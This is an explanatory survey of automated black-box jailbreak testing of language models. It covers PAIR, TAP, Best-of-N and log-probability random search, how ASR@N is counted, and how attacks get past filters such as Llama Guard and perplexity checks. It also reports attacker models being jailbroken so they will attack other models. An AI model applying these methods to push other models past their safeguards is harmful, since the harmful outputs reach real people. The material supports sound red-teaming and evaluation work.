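# Automated query-based jailbreaks as black-box robustness checks for language models

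## What is an automated black-box jailbreak test?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for malware or a phishing email. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, and they keep finding wordings that work. Developers also employ people to attack their models before release, a practice called red teaming, but Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench* that manual red teaming scales poorly and cannot explore every situation a model might meet. In an automated test, a program searches for jailbreaks by sending a prompt to the model, passing the response to a grader, and repeating until a response counts as harmful or it reaches its limit on attempts. The test is black-box if the program sees only what the model returns, as a paying customer would, and not the numerical weights inside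 it.

### The parts of a test

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single jailbreak attempt as a pipeline. An attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, the target model (the model under attack) responds, and a judge marks the response 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for anything else. A test also needs a set of harmful requests to run attempts on and a rule for when to stop.

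*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) defines the task for one request as a search for a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is a response sampled from the target given P. Most chat models sample by picking each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and compliance the next.

The target of a test includes the model, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and the maximum length of a response. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length could change measured success by up to 30% under the simple phrase-matching judges used in earlier work. They fixed it at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

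The procedure that proposes prompts can be very simple. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then rewritten with a fixed collection of known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. This is a black-box test, and its first round provides the baseline that every test needs by measuring how often the target complies without an attack. But it tries each rewritten prompt only once and doesn't use the target's responses to choose later prompts.

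Query-based attacks try many versions of the same request. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the method of Chao and colleagues, a second language model, called the attacker, writes a prompt, reads the target's response and the judge's verdict, and revises the prompt. Best-of-N sampling, which Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), responds to each refusal by making another random alteration to the request, such as scrambled letters or odd capitals, without using the refusal to guide the change.

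Both methods stop at the first success or when they reach a prompt limit. PAIR's standard limit is 90 prompts per request, in 30 parallel conversations of up to three rounds each. Hughes and colleagues allowed 10,000 prompts per request.

The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. The simplest rule counts any response without stock refusal phrases as a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues had a model grade every response and then checked the flagged ones by hand, a sensible precaution because automated judges make mistakes. In many attacks, the judge's verdicts also guide the search or determine when it ends, so the attack can exploit the judge's mistakes as readily as the target's. For this reason, the maintainers of the public benchmark JailbreakBench do not let people who submit attacks use its official judge during the search.

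### The usual sets of requests

Three public collections recur in this literature. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must get the model to reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours, which are instructions the model should refuse. The behaviours overlap a good deal, so many experiments use a subset of 50 without the near-duplicates. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) still used that subset.

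HarmBench is larger and more varied, with 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text and 110 combine text with an image. Of the 510, 100 are for developing attacks and defences and 410 are for the final test. Few experiments use all of them. For example, Hughes and colleagues used 159 of the plain text requests.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. Of these, 55 are original and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. Each harmful behaviour is paired with a harmless one on the same topic, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

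These numbers are small. In a set of 50, each request accounts for two percentage points of the result. A request also belongs in such a set only if complying with it would do harm, and some requests don't meet that condition. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Models in that comparison had complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts without any attack. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly broke the developer's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. A high success rate on prompts like these is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

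Developers can train a model on published test requests before the model is tested on them. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts private partly for that reason.

### Counting successes

A query is one prompt sent to the target and the target's response. The query budget is the maximum number of queries an attack may make for one harmful request. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in the test set for which the attack succeeds.

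Chouldechova and colleagues rightly object that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading. It sounds like the fraction of attacks that work, but it usually means the fraction of goals the attacker reached, however many attacks that took. Mazeika and colleagues instead define ASR as the share of individual test cases that succeed, which equals the share of requests that succeed only if each request gets exactly one try.

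Writing the number of attempts into the name removes most of the confusion. ASR@N is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If s<sub>ij</sub> is 1 when attempt j on request i succeeds and 0 when it fails, then for n requests

ASR@N = (1/n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> max(s<sub>i1</sub>, s<sub>i2</sub>, …, s<sub>iN</sub>).

The maximum is 1 if any attempt succeeds, so one success counts as much as a hundred. Here is an invented test with five requests and four attempts at each.

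| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Any success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refuses | refuses | complies | refuses | yes |
| B | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | no |
| C | complies | refuses | refuses | complies | yes |
| D | refuses | complies | refuses | refuses | yes |
| E | refuses | refuses | refuses | complies | yes |

The target complied in 5 of its 20 responses, a rate of 25%. It complied at least once on 4 of the 5 requests, so ASR@4 is 80%. Both figures are correct, and a developer could quote the first while a critic quoted the second from the same test. ASR@1 is less clear because the first column alone gives 20% and the last gives 40%. The average over the four columns, 25%, is a better estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds.

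Stopping at the first success on each request changes the success rate per response but not ASR@4. Had the attack stopped this way, it would have used 14 queries instead of 20, and 4 of them would have succeeded. The rate per response would then be 29%, while ASR@4 would still be 80%.

A tester could also count a request as a success only if every attempt at it succeeds. No request in the table meets that standard, so the score would be zero. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this stricter count to measure how reliably an attack works. ASR@N is the relevant figure for someone who needs only one harmful answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports give the per-attempt and cumulative results side by side.

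Something must also vary between the N attempts, either the prompt or the target's behaviour (*Depth, Not Breadth*, 2026). If the target always gave the same response to the same prompt, sending one prompt four times would fill each row of the table with four copies of a single result.

The gap can be far wider with real models than in the toy table. Hughes and colleagues got harmful responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 0.6% of requests when they asked once in plain words, and on 78% when they tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. The second method changed the wording as well as the number of tries, so the rise is not due to repetition alone.

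### Three levels of access

An attack is limited by what the tester can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three settings by this access, and the main attack families can be grouped the same way.

| Access | What the tester sees | Attacks that need no more than this |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, internal states and gradients | GCG |
| Black-box with log-probabilities | The text, plus scores for its tokens | Random search on a suffix |
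| Black-box, text alone | The text | PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N |

A gradient measures how a small change in the input would alter the output, and computing it requires the model's weights. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token, and some commercial interfaces return it with the text. Log-probabilities help an attacker because they can show that the model came much closer to agreeing in one refusal than in another, even when the two refusals read the same. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses them to decide which random changes to a prompt to keep. It uses other methods against the Claude models of the time, which did not return log-probabilities.

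PAIR uses only the text of the target model's responses. So does TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a related method that arranges the attacker model's attempts as a branching tree. Best-of-N needs even less information, since it uses the response only to decide whether to stop.

These requirements apply to the model the search runs on. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches on an open model with full access and then sends the finished prompt to a closed one.

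The standard point of comparison is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the white-box attack that Zou and colleagues published alongside AdvBench. GCG appends a suffix, a short string of tokens that usually reads as gibberish, to the unchanged harmful request. It searches for a suffix that makes the model more likely to open its response by agreeing, on the theory that a model that has begun to agree will continue. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to estimate roughly which token swaps in the suffix would help most, measures the exact effect of each swap in a random batch of these, and keeps the best. It usually tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or about 256,000 queries for one request. When run separately on each of 100 AdvBench behaviours, it succeeded on 99% with Vicuna-7B and 56% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open models from 2023. Zou and colleagues also tried suffixes from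 open models on closed ones, counting an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2.

### Why test without gradients?

The simplest reason is that most outsiders have no choice. The companies behind closed models do not release the weights, so nobody outside can compute a gradient, and transfer attacks are an inconsistent substitute, as the spread from 86.6% to 2.1% suggests. A method that needs only text can run against any model with a public interface. However, the terms of service may forbid adversarial testing, which is partly why Maple and colleagues left closed models out of their benchmark.

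Testers who have the model's weights also have reason to use black-box tests. A defence can make gradients useless to an attacker even though successful attacks still exist, which is called gradient masking. When a gradient-based attack fails against such a defence, the defence looks stronger than it is. Even without masking, gradients are a poorer guide for language than for images, because a prompt changes by whole tokens rather than by the tiny amounts possible in an image, and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in ways the gradient does not predict. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they examined more than 90% of the time, but they still call gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

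## How does one language model search for jailbreaks in another?

A second language model can do the part of a red-teamer's job that is hardest to script, which is reading a refusal and thinking of another way to ask. PAIR is the simplest method built on this idea, and TAP extends it. Both produce readable prompts, unlike GCG.

### PAIR step by step

The tester first gives the attacker model standing instructions that state the harmful request and explain the task. Chao and colleagues then run a conversation, which they call a stream, through four steps:

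1. The attacker writes a candidate prompt, with a short assessment of how it improves on the last one.
2. The target receives that prompt alone and responds.
3. The judge marks the pair of prompt and response as a jailbreak or not.
4. After a jailbreak the search stops and returns the prompt. Otherwise the prompt, response and verdict join the attacker's history, and the attacker tries again.

The attacker has access to the full history of its stream, while the target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation. Earlier suspicious requests therefore can't make the target more likely to refuse. A successful prompt also has to work without any earlier turns, which makes it easy to try on other models.

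Chao and colleagues mainly used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, as the attacker. They set its temperature to 1 so that its prompts would vary, and the target's to 0 so that its responses would vary as little as possible. Nearly all the difference between attempts therefore comes from the attacker's wording.

PAIR normally runs 30 streams of three rounds each, so its search is wide and shallow. Chao and colleagues chose this setup after trying deeper streams. They found jailbreaks most often in the first or second round, with diminishing returns after that. Beyond 50 rounds, the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself. Much of PAIR's success seems to come from starting again many times rather than from refining each attempt.

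The streams are split among three sets of instructions, each built around a different style of persuasion. On Vicuna, the role-playing set accounted for 82 of the 88 successes. Ninety queries may therefore cover a narrower range of approaches than readers would expect, and a target trained mainly to resist role-play could do well on this test without being robust in general.

Chao and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker's instructions to see which ones mattered. Success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76% without worked examples, and to 87% without the written assessment of each new prompt. The smaller drop may be noise, since the unmodified method scored 93% in this experiment but 88% in the main results with the same attacker and target.

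### What PAIR found

The main results come from testing models from 2023 and early 2024 on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge because it rarely mistook a harmless response for a jailbreak.

| Target | ASR within 90 queries | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 20 |
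| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 61 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 58 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 | 89 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 88 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | 90 |

Chao and colleagues report the two middle columns. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that every failed search used its full 90 queries. It better shows how many queries a test takes because it includes the failed searches. The "twenty queries" in the paper's title fits Vicuna, but GPT-4 took about 58 queries per request, or roughly 120 for each jailbreak found. The low figure for Claude Instant is based on three successes.

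Even so, a successful PAIR search on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Many of the prompts PAIR found also worked on other models. Of those that broke GPT-4, 71% also broke Vicuna, 65% broke GPT-3.5 and 44% broke Gemini Pro. Of those that broke Vicuna, 27% also broke GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's. Chao and colleagues think readable prompts transfer better because they exploit weaknesses that models share through similar training data. But almost none of the prompts worked on Llama-2 or the Claude models, which had also resisted PAIR's direct search.

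Readable prompts are also harder to filter. A perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. SmoothLLM, a defence that tests several randomly altered copies of each prompt, cut PAIR's rate to 39%. For both defences, Chao and colleagues replayed prompts from a search on the undefended model, so the attacker could not adapt.

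### TAP adds branches and pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR's single line of attempts into a tree. An evaluator model works alongside the attacker, and each round has four stages:

1. The attacker writes several variations of every prompt still in play.
2. The evaluator deletes variations that have drifted off topic, before they cost a query.
3. The target responds to the rest, and the evaluator scores each response from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
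4. If nothing scores 10, the highest-scoring prompts go through to the next round and the others are dropped.

The more harmless an attacker model makes a request sound, the more likely it is to drift into asking for something that is harmless. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a request about cutting down a stop sign that turns into one about repairing a fallen sign, and a target that answers the second request has not been jailbroken.

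TAP has three settings: the number of variations per prompt (4), the number of prompts kept after each round (10) and the maximum number of rounds (10). PAIR is the special case with one variation and no pruning. If the evaluator removed no prompts as off topic, TAP would send 4 queries in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a maximum of 340.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on the 50-request subset of AdvBench, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator.

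| Target | TAP: ASR | TAP: average queries | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

(The paper's introduction gives PAIR 37.7 queries on GPT-4, but its results table lists that number under GPT-3.5.)

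TAP clearly outperformed PAIR on the three GPT-4 models, succeeding on more requests with fewer queries. The Claude 3 Opus result is harder to interpret because TAP used twice as many queries as PAIR there. PAIR also had a lower query limit. It averaged exactly 60 queries on Llama-2 without ever succeeding, so its maximum must have been 60, compared with 340 for TAP. Some of TAP's advantage on difficult requests may come from its higher limit.

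Neither method had much success against Llama-2. For the same requests, Mehrotra and colleagues list a 54% success rate for GCG on that model, a figure they took from an earlier version of the PAIR experiments. Chao and colleagues later reported only 2% for GCG on Llama-2, using JailbreakBench requests and Llama Guard as the judge. Both methods need fewer queries than GCG in either comparison, but the ranking by success rate depends on which comparison is used.

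To separate the effects of branching and pruning, Mehrotra and colleagues removed one at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again.

| Version | ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| No off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |

Branching raised the success rate more than off-topic pruning did. Without branching, the search succeeded on only 48% of requests, even though Mehrotra and colleagues ran it 40 times per request and counted a request as a success if any run worked. Off-topic pruning mostly saved queries. Without it, the search needed more than twice as many, and success fell by 12 points (six of the 50 requests). The researchers suggest that off-topic prompts scored well enough to push useful ones out of the ten places. Both versions still pruned by score at the end of each round, so the experiment doesn't measure what that stage contributes.

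TAP also remained effective when Llama Guard screened the target's responses and replaced unsafe ones with a refusal. Its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 90% to 84%, while PAIR's fell from 60% to 39%. On GPT-4o, the screening raised TAP's average number of queries from 16.2 to 50.0.

TAP is still in use. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports 96% success for TAP against Llama Scout, with an average of 25.4 trials per goal.

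### How much does the attacker matter?

PAIR and TAP can run with almost any attacker model, so their success rates depend on the attacker as well as the target. Chao and colleagues tested three attackers against Vicuna. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna (attacking a copy of itself) on 78%, and GPT-3.5, the largest of the three, on 69%. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training held it back and that open models are easier to keep to the required output format.

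A capable model can make a poor attacker for reasons unrelated to its skill at persuasion. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), which tests coding assistants, ran the same attack program with each of three models as the attacker. The program scored 58% with Llama-3.3-70B, 72% with GPT-4o mini and 74% with GPT-4o. More than a third of the Llama model's tool calls failed because it formatted them wrongly, a mistake the other two almost never made.

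In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 22 open models to stop refusing requests, so that they would be willing to act as attackers. They tested these attackers against 29 targets, including closed reasoning models, in more than 600 pairs. They ran each pair on 50 HarmBench requests with up to four methods: PAIR, TAP, a method that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, and Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation. A judge that played no part in the search scored every response. The result for each pair is the attack success rate (ASR@25) of its most successful method.

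As a measure of general ability they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Three trends came out of the comparison.

- Better models are better attackers. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84.
- Better models are also harder targets. Success declined slowly as a target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, about 0.62, and fell quickly once the target was ahead.
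- Attack success tracked scores in social-science subjects, such as psychology, more closely than scores in science and engineering.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the third trend reflects skill at persuasion. That is plausible, but an exam doesn't measure persuasion directly, and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others.

The first two trends combine into a curve. Scores and success rates both lie between 0 and 1, so Panfilov and colleagues convert them with the logit function, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches that range over all the real numbers. The capability gap between attacker a and target t is

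δ = logit(score of a) − logit(score of t),

and the fitted line is logit(ASR) = kδ + b. They fit a line to each target separately. The median line, which leaves out the targets that fit badly, has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

Putting an attacker with a score of 0.62 into the formula gives these predictions:

| Target's exam score | Capability gap δ | Predicted ASR@25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 68% |
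| 0.62 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.75 | −0.61 | 14% |
| 0.85 | −1.25 | 5% |

The attacker is the same in every row, and the formula does not account for how carefully the developer trained the target to refuse. A tester who uses a 2023 attacker against a much stronger model should therefore expect a low success rate whether or not the model is robust. If the developer then switches to a more capable target and the rate falls again, the wider capability gap may explain the drop even if safety training has not improved. Testers can address this by using the strongest attacker available and reporting which one they used.

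The curve also means a target that once resisted every attacker can become vulnerable when someone releases a better open model, even if the target hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest deployed models after each such release.

Safety training can still outweigh the capability gap. Four early Llama models (the three Llama-2 sizes and Llama-3-8B) resisted attackers far more capable than themselves and don't fit the curve. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to Llama-2's unusual readiness to refuse and to Llama-3-8B probably having been trained against attacks. Later Llama models fit the curve again. The gap is therefore a useful default for judging a result, and if a target resists attacks much better than the gap predicts, its safety training is probably the reason.

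The same paper extends the curve to human red-teamers by assuming an exam score of 0.898 for them, and forecasts that they will become less effective as models improve. This is the weakest part of the argument because people, as Panfilov and colleagues point out, reuse a trick that worked on one request when they try the next, which the four automated methods don't do.

Panfilov and colleagues found that changing the judge inside PAIR while keeping the attacker fixed barely affected ASR@25. A better judge picked out the most promising prompt more reliably, but it didn't lead the attacker to write better prompts. An expensive judge inside the search may therefore be a waste of money, provided that a reliable judge grades all the responses afterwards.

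They also found that Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP when all three used the same attackers and the same number of queries. They attribute Crescendo's original reputation to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker in its first tests. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* found the opposite order on Llama Scout, where Crescendo succeeded every time and needed 9.4 trials per goal, compared with 25.4 for TAP. Rankings based on one attacker and one target therefore don't generalize well to other pairs.

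*Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (2025) describes two ways weaker attacker models fail in multi-turn attacks. They misjudge their progress, sometimes recording partial compliance as a refusal. They also write overly direct prompts, even when their plan is sensible, so the target detects the harmful intent.

### Reasoning models as attackers

A reasoning model can plan in hidden text before it writes to the target, which ought to help with both failings. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) wrote 70 harmful requests, gave four reasoning models a single set of instructions, and left each to hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets. Unlike in PAIR, the target could see the whole conversation. Three judge models rated each response for harm from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak.

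The headline result of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a maximum-score response from at least one of the 36 attacker–target pairs at some point in ten turns. Each request therefore had up to 360 chances, spread over nine targets. Only 2.31% to 7.89% of individual responses got the maximum score, depending on the type of request.

Results for each attacker say more. These are the shares of requests for which it got the maximum score from at least one target:

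| Attacker | Requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% |

With 70 requests, the difference between the top two models means little. The 2025 preprint by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gives 95% confidence intervals of 81% to 95% for DeepSeek-R1 and 77% to 93% for Grok 3 Mini. The gap between these two and Qwen3 is real. Qwen3 often explained its strategy to the target, and sometimes mixed up its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Refusals by the attacking model were again a problem, as DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue once it had identified the jailbreak as successful.

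Targets varied just as widely. Across all four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximum-harm response to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61%, o4-mini to 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, which is two requests. The conversations clearly account for the high rates, because when Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, no target gave a maximum-harm response to more than 4.28% of them.

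The experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues shows that some reasoning models are strong attackers with almost no setup, but it leaves open how much of that strength comes from reasoning. They call reasoning essential because DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, got only four maximum scores in 900 responses when it played the attacker. But they tested only one such model, on a subset of the requests, and its average harm score of 0.885 was higher than the 0.55 of Qwen3, which does reason.

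Safety training limits this approach because many frontier models refuse to help with red teaming. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) got around this by first jailbreaking the attacker, which would then attack other models and sometimes a copy of itself. Panfilov and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the best attacker models now match experienced human red-teamers.

### Training the attacker

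An exam score doesn't show whether a model has been trained specifically to attack other models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their framework, but note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) shows that judging an attacker by its general ability alone can underestimate it. The paper's attacker trained only against Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, yet its success rate averaged 81.5% across 12 targets, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The next best method averaged 44.2 points lower. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacker for success, made it more successful against all 12 targets than an earlier version had been.

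OpenAI took this much further in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained the company's GPT-5.5 model as an attacker, using about as much computing power as a large production training run. The attacker and a varied group of defending models trained against each other, so each side's improvements made the other's task harder. Most of the published results concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. This differs from getting a model to comply with a user's harmful request, although the training included such requests too.

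An experiment by Wallace and colleagues addresses whether an attacker learns from its failures, which PAIR's shallow streams had put in doubt. They gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries, which it used either for independent attempts or for a sequence of attempts in which it saw the result of each. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. It received more information than PAIR's attacker does, including log-probabilities and judges' comments, and it had a different task, which was to make the target break its developer's instructions. Still, the result suggests that extra rounds added little in PAIR partly because of the limitations of 2023 attackers.

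Training an attacker improved its results beyond what feedback alone achieved. In prompt-injection scenarios targeting GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers when it had to write a single attack without trying it first. It did better once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. *SIRAJ* (2025) reported a similar pattern in tests of AI agents. Its trained attacker gained more from extra rounds against GPT-5 than DeepSeek-R1 did, even though its training had covered only three rounds.

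The attacker model can also keep training during the attack. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates the attacker's weights while the attacker works on each request, using only the target's responses. With 120 samples per request, this raised average success to 72.4%, from 55.9% for the same kind of search with fixed weights. A query limit therefore means little without a description of the attacker, including whether it learns during the attack.

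A trained attacker is a less reliable test of a model that was trained on its attacks. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6, far below its rate on earlier models, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues guard against this by testing on scenarios they had kept out of training. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack they replayed, but those attacks came from a 2025 competition against older models, so none were designed for GPT-5.6. An outside attacker that sent new queries and had played no part in the model's training would be a harder test.

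## What can random search do with returned log-probabilities?

PAIR and TAP need an attacker model to read the target's responses because the target returns only text. If the interface also returns log-probabilities, a much simpler program can run the search. Andriushchenko and colleagues add a suffix to a prompt, change part of it at random, and keep the change if it makes the model more likely to open its response with an agreeable word. They repeat this up to thousands of times, without a second language model to propose the changes.

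### Why one number is worth more than a refusal

In this invented search of six queries, the program compares each new suffix with the best one so far.

| Query | Response | Probability of an agreeable first word | Log-probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuses | 0.0001 | −9.2 | starting point |
| 2 | refuses | 0.00005 | −9.9 | discard |
| 3 | refuses | 0.0004 | −7.8 | keep |
| 4 | refuses | 0.0003 | −8.1 | discard |
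| 5 | refuses | 0.01 | −4.6 | keep |
| 6 | complies | 0.6 | −0.5 | keep |

If the first five suffixes all drew the same refusal, a tester who saw only text would have no reason to prefer one over another. Log-probabilities rank all five, and the tester can use that ranking to choose the sixth. A yes-or-no verdict is an especially poor guide when success is rare. If one random change in 10,000 produced a jailbreak, each verdict would carry about 0.0015 bits of information on average, because the tester would already know the answer was almost certainly no.

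Write r for the prompt containing the harmful request, x for the suffix and t for the agreeable first token. The search tries to maximise

L(x) = log p(t | r, x),

and it moves from x to an altered suffix x′ only if L(x′) > L(x). This is optimisation because the program has a quantity to increase and a rule for increasing it. It is gradient-free because the program uses only the value of L at each suffix it tries, never the slope. Random search measures the effect of each change, as GCG does, but has no gradient to suggest which changes to try.

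Both methods assume that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to comply, which isn't always true. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried suffixes of different lengths on Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. The longest, at 60 tokens, had the lowest success rate, even though some other lengths made an agreeable first word less likely. They often saw very long suffixes lead a model to agree and then answer an unrelated request. The log-probability can guide the search, but a judge still has to read the full response.

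### Prompt, search and starting point

The main experiment used 50 AdvBench requests and counted a response as a jailbreak only if GPT-4 scored it 10 out of 10. Each search ran for up to 10,000 iterations and could restart up to 10 times, so one request could use up to 100,000 queries, although a single restart was usually enough.

The attack has two other parts besides the search. One is a hand-written prompt template, which stays the same for all requests to a given model. The other is self-transfer, Andriushchenko and colleagues' term for starting the search on a harder request with a suffix that already worked on an easier one. Their results show how much each part adds.

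| Target | Template alone | Template and search | Template, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | not reported | 100% |

The Llama models provide the clearest evidence for random search. The template alone never worked on Llama-3-8B, but with random search added, the attack succeeded on every request. Both Llama models in the table had resisted the attacker models of Panfilov and colleagues, but that did not mean they were robust.

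On Llama-2-7B, the search and the starting point each added 50 percentage points to the success rate. On GPT-4 Turbo, success rose from 28% to 96%, or from 14 to 48 of 50 requests, but search and self-transfer were introduced together, so either could account for most of the gain.

The search depends heavily on a good prompt, as the results on GPT-4o show. The standard template scored 0%, and adding random search made little difference. Andriushchenko and colleagues then wrote a custom template, using the log-probabilities on one example request to guide their edits, and it reached 72% without any search. Changing the template also mattered for R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. The attack's success rate therefore reflects the template writers' skill as well as the strength of the search, and another team using the same algorithm could get a much lower rate.

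Self-transfer also complicates the query count. On Llama-3-8B, most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations when the search began from a suffix borrowed from another request. Fewer than 10% needed 4,000 iterations, a run that took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor. A full count should include the queries used to find the borrowed suffix. The 50 requests are also not independent tests, because one lucky suffix can help with many of them.

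Errors by the judge alone probably don't explain the 100% success rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues regraded the responses with a phrase-matching rule and two other models, and success stayed near 100% in almost all cases. But they warn that a response with a perfect score may still be of little use to an attacker.

The search could not run directly on the Claude models, and transfer to them was again inconsistent. Suffixes found on GPT-4 worked for every request on Claude 3 Sonnet but for none on Claude 3 Opus or Claude 2.1.

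### How much do gradients add?

Two teams had published related searches in February 2024. The PAL attack (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses an open model as a stand-in for the closed target. It uses the stand-in's gradients to propose changes to a suffix, filters the proposals with the same model, and sends only the best ones to the target. The team also tested RAL, a version that drops the stand-in and proposes changes at random.

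Each attack could make up to 25,000 queries for each of 50 AdvBench requests. Two of the researchers read the responses and decided which were harmful.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 4% | 80% | 58% |
| RAL | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| PAL | 48% | 78% | 70% |
| PAL, stand-in trained on the target's responses | 42% | 84% | 74% |

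On Llama-2, even the fully random version did much better than TAP. TAP's first two figures come from Mehrotra and colleagues, who graded only the best-scoring response to each request, but this difference in grading probably doesn't explain the 22-point gap. The methods' results were much closer on GPT-3.5.

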